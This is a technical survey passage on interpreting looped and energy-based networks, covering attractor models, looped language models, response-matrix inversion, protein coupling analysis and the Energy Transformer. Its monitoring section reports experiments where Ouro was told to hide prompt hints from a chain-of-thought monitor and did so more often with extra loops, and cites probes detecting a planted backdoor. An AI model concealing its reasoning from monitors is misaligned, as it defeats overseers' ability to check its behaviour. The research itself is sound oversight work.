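Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad trained language models to settle from the start. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer, the backbone, proposes an output vector y₀. A smaller network then refines it by repeating

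y ← f(y + y₀)

until y nearly stops changing. The largest model, with 770 million parameters, scored higher on a set of standard benchmarks than a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text, though it was slightly worse at predicting held-out text.

The trained model performed best with one refinement step, and the backbone's proposal was almost as good without any. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. The error signal from the settled output also trains the backbone, which learns to produce a proposal close to where the loop would have ended.

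Studying the loop would explain very little of how such a model answers, because most of the computation happens in one pass through a backbone without loops, where ordinary circuit tools apply. However, nobody has shown that this backbone is easier to trace than any other transformer. The results are also averages over many tokens, so the model may still need the loop for a few difficult ones.

In other looped models, too, many predictions stop changing early. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in Ouro, Parcae and the converted OLMo, the top prediction for 76–89% of answer tokens was final after the first loop. Huginn was slower, with 33% final after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11. Much of any written answer is easy to predict from the words before it, so these percentages may be a poor guide to how early predictions settle for the few tokens that depend on reasoning.

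### Which circuit tools still work?

Some tools need only small changes. Wang and Reid fitted the Jacobian lens separately at different loops of Huginn and got almost identical maps, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. Researchers can therefore fit the lens at one loop and reuse it at others, as long as the distance from the state to the lens's target stays the same.

Following information from one loop to the next is harder. Given a riddle about the currency of the boot-shaped country, Ouro represented Italy in both its second and third loops, but a linear map from one to the other did not preserve that representation. Ouro is trained so that its state gives a usable prediction at the end of every loop, so each loop converts its results into a form close to the next word, and the following loop has to convert them back. In Huginn, the linear maps work over only about two loops.

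This rebuilding helps explain why patches to Ouro worked better when Wang and Reid held them in place through every remaining loop. In Huginn, they found that patching within the last two loops or so worked as well as patching throughout.

The logit lens can miss intermediate steps. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, it tracked every hop in only one training run for each number of loops, although probes worked in most runs. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a 30-million-parameter looped model to combine up to ten facts. The model's output scores switched abruptly to the right answer, usually within a single loop, and the intermediate facts never appeared among its top-ranked tokens. A researcher using only the logit lens might conclude that such a model jumped straight to the answer.

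### Monitoring reasoning that is never written out

Developers often monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Loops could allow more of that reasoning to stay in the hidden state. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) put hints in Ouro's prompts and told it to conceal them. A second model read the written reasoning and judged whether the hint had determined the answer. With eight loops instead of four, the smaller Ouro's score for revealing such hints fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems. The score also fell on science and engineering problems, but not consistently on five other kinds of task.

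Ouro was trained with four loops, and its layers drift from their usual roles when it runs more. The fall may therefore come partly from running more loops than the model was trained with, even though its accuracy held up on average. The researchers also compared a different looped model with six ordinary ones. When told to conceal the hint, the looped model scored 78.8% on average, and the others scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. That model loops only twice, so its result can't show what many loops would do, but it shows that a looped design need not make written reasoning less revealing.

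Monitors can also read the hidden state directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment on a model that reasons in hidden vectors and had a planted backdoor, in which probes detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked aligned. Finding a planted behaviour is easier than finding an unknown one, because researchers know what to train the probe on.

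How often a monitor should check a model's state depends on what the loop does. The last few loops may contain most of the information needed if the model keeps recomputing the same result, as Huginn does, but they may not if it works through a sequence. In Sesodia and colleagues' walks, a node could be decoded for only about two loops after the model had passed it, so checking only the final state would show where the walk ended but miss most of the route.

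## Can an energy function or a set of couplings be the explanation?

Couplings or an energy function can explain a network by giving the rule behind every run, rather than the steps of one run. A complete explanation of this kind needs the variables, the constraints among them, the strength of each constraint, and a rule for resolving conflicts. For the hand-designed 4×4 Sudoku network, one short description covers every puzzle: it has 64 on-off units, "exactly one" constraints of equal strength, and one-at-a-time updates that never raise the energy.

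An energy function doesn't include the rule for resolving conflicts. With the same energy function, a network that only moves downhill in energy gets stuck at the grid made from halves of two solutions, while a Boltzmann machine can escape it.

To explain a trained network this way, researchers usually have to recover the couplings from its behaviour. Disturbing one variable and seeing which others change can suggest couplings that don't exist.

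### Couplings and responses

Suppose that three units form a chain, with a coupling of 0.5 between neighbours and nothing joining the two ends. We push one unit by a constant amount of 1, let the network settle again, and record how far every unit has moved. Doing this for each unit in turn gives the response matrix (I − W)⁻¹, where W contains the couplings:

```
1.5  1    0.5
1    2    1
0.5  1    1.5
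```

The end units respond to each other by 0.5, because the middle unit passes the disturbance along. Ignoring small responses doesn't solve the problem, because units with no direct coupling can respond to each other more strongly than units that have one. If the couplings in the chain were 0.6, the end units would respond to each other by 1.29, while two separate units with a direct coupling of 0.3 would respond by only 0.33.

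Inverting the response matrix recovers the truth:

```
 1    -0.5   0
-0.5   1    -0.5
 0    -0.5   1
```

This is I − W, so its off-diagonal entries are the couplings with their signs reversed, and the zeros in the corners mean that the two ends are not directly coupled. The response matrix sums the influence along every path, so we can recover the direct couplings by inverting it, without listing the paths.

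Cell biologists use this inversion to map signalling networks, in a method called modular response analysis. *Modeling unveils sex differences of signaling networks in mouse embryonic stem cells* calls the direct effect of one node on another a local response and the total effect a global response. The researchers measured global responses after 30 minutes, long enough for the signals to reach a new steady state but too short for extensive changes in gene activity. They then estimated the local responses from the global ones. Such an experiment can work even if nobody knows how strongly each drug affects its target, because that unknown strength only multiplies a row of the inverse by a constant and leaves its zeros in place.

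The result depends on the choice of variables. *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* notes that the method requires the chosen modules to be insulated from one another. Leaving out a variable also causes errors. If we measured only the two end units of the chain, the response matrix would have rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and inverting it would give a coupling of 0.25 between the two units. That number correctly describes them with the middle unit hidden, but a researcher could easily mistake it for a real connection. In a nonlinear network, the recovered couplings apply only near the state where we measured them.

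### Recovering contacts in proteins

The most complete real example of this approach comes from proteins. A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid. It folds so that positions far apart in the chain can touch. If a mutation at one position weakens a contact, a mutation at the other can compensate. Over evolution, the amino acids at the two positions therefore become correlated, and researchers can measure the correlation by lining up thousands of related sequences.

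Correlations mislead in the same way as responses. If position i touches j and j touches k, then i and k will also be correlated even if they never interact, as *From Principal Component to Direct Coupling Analysis of Coevolution in Proteins* explains. The mathematics can even be identical. Give the three-unit chain the energy

½(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²) − 0.5z₁z₂ − 0.5z₂z₃

and let its state vary randomly, as in a Boltzmann machine at temperature 1. The covariances between the units then form exactly the response matrix above.

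Direct coupling analysis looks for the couplings that would produce the observed correlations. It fits an energy to the aligned sequences,

E(a) = −Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) − Σ w_ij(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ is the amino acid at position i, hᵢ describes that position's own preferences, and w_ij is a table with one number for every combination of amino acids at positions i and j. The second sum counts each pair once. Lower energy makes a sequence more probable. This is a Potts model, which extends the Hopfield energy to variables with more than two values. In its simplest version, according to *Elements of Coevolution in Biological Sequences* (2012), researchers take minus the inverse of the correlation matrix as the couplings, after adjusting that matrix so that an inverse exists. *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (2012) got better results with the pseudolikelihood method, which fits the model by predicting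 each position from all the others.

The researchers then score each pair by its direct information. *Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing* (2009) defines this score using an imaginary system that contains only the two positions and their coupling. Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues tested the score on 131 protein families with known structures in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (2011). On average, 84% of the 20 highest-scoring pairs were true contacts. In a family they describe in detail, 19 of the top 20 pairs were contacts, compared with 13 when they ranked pairs by mutual information, an ordinary measure of correlation.

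Some of the errors came from variables missing from the model. In one family, three of the top 20 pairs were far apart within a single protein. Seven copies of this protein form a ring, though, and all three pairs were close together when the researchers measured from one copy to the next. In another family, two coupled positions were more than 14 ångströms apart in a single copy, but both touched the same manganese ion in the paired form of the protein. Morcos and colleagues think the ion links them, much as the hidden middle unit links the ends of the chain.

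### Reading couplings from a language model

Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids. One of them, ESM-2, can predict contacts from a single sequence, without an alignment of related proteins. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) introduce the categorical Jacobian, a way to extract pairwise couplings from such models. They change each position to each of the 20 amino acids in turn and record how this changes the model's score for every amino acid at every position. A protein with 100 positions gives an array of 2,000 × 2,000 numbers. They then combine the 400 numbers for each pair of positions into one score and correct for positions that score highly with every other position.

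For a Potts model, this procedure returns the couplings exactly. The model's score for amino acid b at position j is hⱼ(b) plus the sum of w_ij(aᵢ, b) over the other positions. Changing position i from a to a′ therefore changes the score by

w_ij(a′, b) − w_ij(a, b)

and subtracting averages removes the part that depends on the original amino acid. No inversion is necessary, because every other amino acid stays the same during the test. Very small changes to the input had too little effect on ESM-2, so the researchers had to replace whole amino acids.

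In a test on 1,431 proteins, about 80% of the method's highest-scoring pairs were true contacts, counting only pairs of positions more than 24 apart in the chain. The figure was 67% for a method that inverts the covariance matrix of related sequences and 87% for a predictor trained on known structures. The couplings from ESM-2 also correlated with those from the inversion method, and the correlation grew with model size up to about 150 million parameters.

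ESM-2 makes a single pass through its layers, so this is evidence that researchers can recover learned constraints from a network, but not that the network settles. Zhang and colleagues also found that the couplings depend on context. They hid all of a protein except two segments of 11 amino acids, then gradually revealed the neighbouring positions. In one protein, the model missed the contact between the segments with 13 neighbours visible on each side, but recovered it completely with 14. They concluded that ESM-2 recognises pairs of sequence fragments and looks up stored statistics about them.

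### Does the model compute with these couplings?

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, renamed the amino acids consistently throughout each family, for example by changing every A to L and every L to K. This preserves all the correlations between positions, so a Potts model fitted to the renamed sequences must predict the same contacts, as the paper proves. The table shows what fraction of its own top predictions each model still made after the renaming.

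| Model | All amino acids renamed at random | Only similar amino acids swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Potts model | 100% | 100% |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 1.5% | 65.5% |
| MSA Transformer, which reads an alignment | 14.7% | 53.6% |
| AMPLIFY | 5.6% | 41.4% |

Swapping only similar amino acids changes fewer positions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison on the protein cytochrome c. Swaps within groups of similar amino acids changed 76 of its 104 positions, and ESM-2 still predicted about 70% of the contacts it had predicted for the original sequence. When the researchers put random amino acids at the same 76 positions, ESM-2 predicted only 1.3% of those contacts.

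The language models therefore can't be calculating contacts from correlations alone. They could still have learned couplings during training and be retrieving them by recognising familiar letters, as Zhang and colleagues proposed. The public models weren't trained on renamed proteins, and Batra and Keluskar accept that a model trained on renamed sequences might pass the test. So the categorical Jacobian can accurately describe how a model's predictions depend on its input without describing the steps that produce those predictions.

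In some models, those steps involve specific parts. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) averaged the attention patterns of a few heads, chosen using only ten proteins with known contacts. In ESM-2 with 650 million parameters, this was 9 percentage points more accurate than the categorical Jacobian on 29 proteins unlike any in the training data. It also needed only one pass through the model, while the categorical Jacobian needs about 19 for every position in the protein. Couplings and an ordinary circuit can therefore both be useful descriptions of the same network, with the circuit showing where the information about couplings is.

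Both methods were 30–36 points less accurate on these unfamiliar proteins than on the earlier benchmark. Overlap with the training data may explain some of the original success, although the new proteins may also have been harder. Both methods also failed on two models that process protein sequences in only one direction. For RNA, *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that the categorical Jacobian is noisier than a method that disturbs the model's internal representations.

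### How to test a proposed energy

The first requirement for a proposed energy is that it fall as the network runs, and many functions meet it. In the one-variable solver with attractors at −1 and 1, the function 1 − x² falls on every run that starts between −1 and 1, except from the fixed point at 0. So does any increasing function of it, such as its square. Even −x falls on every run that starts between 0 and 1, but it describes the solver badly because it rises on runs that start between −1 and 0 and doesn't indicate the attractor at −1. A researcher who used only the solver's usual starting state could easily miss the mistake. Tests of the semidefinite-relaxation account of NeuroSAT have mostly checked this first requirement.

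The energy should also predict which wrong answers trap the network. This can reveal the relative strengths of the constraints. Take the grid made from halves of two solutions:

```
1 3 | 4 2
2 4 | 3 1
----+----
2 1 | 4 3
4 3 | 2 1
```

Suppose we change the 2 at the start of the second row to a 3. This removes a repeat from the first column but creates one in the row and another in the box. If every repeat adds 1 to the energy, the energy rises from 4 to 5. If column repeats add 3 and the others still add 1, it falls from 12 to 11. Both energies are zero at the same solutions, but only the first predicts that a network changing one cell at a time would get stuck here. Researchers could use a proposed energy to list such traps before running the network, then start the network near each one. They should also check that it doesn't stop where changing one cell would lower the energy.

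The third test is to remove a constraint. Without the column rules, the mixed grid's energy would be zero, so the network should accept it as a solution. It should still reject a grid that repeats a digit in a row. If it doesn't, the intervention may have damaged the network. This test is easiest when the constraints are part of the input, as in NeuroSAT, where a researcher can delete a clause. A trained Sudoku solver usually stores the rules in its weights, so the researcher has to find them first. The Sudoku model by Hoover, Blayney and Whittington is an exception because it has a separate table of penalties for each pair of cells.

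Researchers can also apply the renaming test used for proteins to Sudoku. Swapping the digits in a puzzle doesn't change Ren and Liu's count of rule violations, but it often changed whether HRM found the solution, so the count can't fully explain HRM's behaviour. An explanation would also need at least something that treats the digits differently, such as the starting state or the way the network encodes the digits.

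### The Energy Transformer

Instead of searching for an energy after training, designers can build one into the network. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, did this for a model that fills in missing parts of images. It divides an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and repeatedly applies one block to all the vectors. The energy has two terms. With one attention head, the first is

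−(1/β) Σ_C ln Σ_B exp(β k_B · q_C)

where q_C is the query of patch C, k_B is the key of another patch B, and β sets how strongly the best matches dominate. This term is low when every patch's query matches the keys of a few other patches. The second term is low when each patch resembles one of the patterns stored in the network's weights.

The vectors move in the direction that lowers the total energy, and the paper proves that the energy never rises if they move continuously. Each patch affects the attention term through both its query and its key, so its update has two parts. The first is ordinary attention, which brings in information from the patches it attends to. The second part, which ordinary transformers don't have, responds to the patches that attend to it. This second part makes the influence between patches mutual and doubles the computation for attention.

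The energy also restricts the weights. The model has no separate value matrix to determine what information attention moves, and both halves of its MLP must use the same weights. In return, researchers can display the vectors, many of the weights and the updates as pieces of an image. Early in a run, almost all the useful updates came from attention, which spread information from visible patches to missing ones. Later, the stored patterns sharpened the result. The model still got larger structures wrong, such as failing to draw both eyes of a dog.

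*Energy Transformer* therefore provides the form of the constraints and the rule for resolving conflicts, but the specific constraints are in thousands of learned weights. A commenter on *Exciting New Interpretability Paper!*, a forum post about the model, said that being able to look at each neuron wouldn't help much with ten billion of them. The commenter wanted simplified models of a network's reasoning, along with the conditions under which they apply. This criticism is fair because an energy formula containing millions of unexplained numbers isn't a short explanation.

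Dehmamy and colleagues note that the one-way attention in GPT-style language models breaks the Energy Transformer's guarantee. Their NRGPT gives each token its own energy. Under the right conditions, the first token settles, then the second, and so on, but a token's energy is certain to fall only once the earlier tokens have stopped changing. On web text, NRGPT's prediction error was 3.47, compared with 2.92 for an ordinary GPT and 3.45 for a GPT that repeats a single block. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from repeating one block rather than from using an energy.

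### A state that is always a possible answer

Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, made the network's state readable and left the update rule mostly unrestricted. In their Sudoku model, the state contains a probability for each digit in each cell. A simplex is the set of all such lists of probabilities for one cell. At each step, a transformer F proposes new probabilities, and the state moves part of the way towards them:

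p ← (1 − β)p + βF(p, x)

Here x is the puzzle and β is the step size, which was 0.7 for Sudoku. The clues stay fixed throughout.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point because the update is continuous and maps the simplex, a closed, bounded and convex set, into itself. It doesn't guarantee that the network will reach a fixed point, that there is only one, or that a fixed point gives the right answer. For example, replacing x with 1 − x keeps it between 0 and 1 and has a fixed point at 0.5, but starting from 0.2, x alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. If each step moved x only 70% of the way to 1 − x, it would settle at 0.5.

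Daulbaev and colleagues point out that other bounded states would also guarantee a fixed point. Probabilities have the advantage that researchers can read the current answer and the model's confidence in it at every step. If one digit in a cell is sufficiently more probable than the others, a small update can't change the answer there. This makes the fixed-point residual easier to interpret than it would be if the state were an arbitrary hidden vector. The model from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* has a hidden state of that kind. In 1,000 runs of the model, none had reached a fixed point when it stopped, although 89% had solved the puzzle.

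The simplex model solved 95.1% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles and 92.0% of the Maze-Hard mazes, compared with 94.2% and 87.0% for the *Fixed-Point Reasoners* model. The two models' training differed in other ways, so the simplex may not be responsible for the gains. Designers can also require the answer to obey certain rules. Requiring a continuous flow from one end of the maze to the other raised accuracy to 96.0%, but requiring each digit's probabilities to add up to 1 in every row, column and box barely changed accuracy on Sudoku.

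Only part of the state is readable, because each Sudoku cell has 16 extra numbers that the model uses for intermediate work and never decodes as digits. The model sometimes settles on a wrong grid, and the design doesn't explain why that grid is stable. The variables are mostly explicit, but the constraints and their strengths are hidden inside F.

The categorical Jacobian could help recover the couplings. A researcher could change the probabilities in one cell, hold all the other cells fixed, and record how F's proposals for those other cells change. If the model has learned the rules as direct couplings, making a 5 more likely in one cell should make it less likely in the 20 cells that share its row, column or box, with little direct effect elsewhere. However, F has nine layers and runs four times within each step, so even one step could include indirect effects. The experiment would have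 to measure each pass through F separately before its results could count as couplings.
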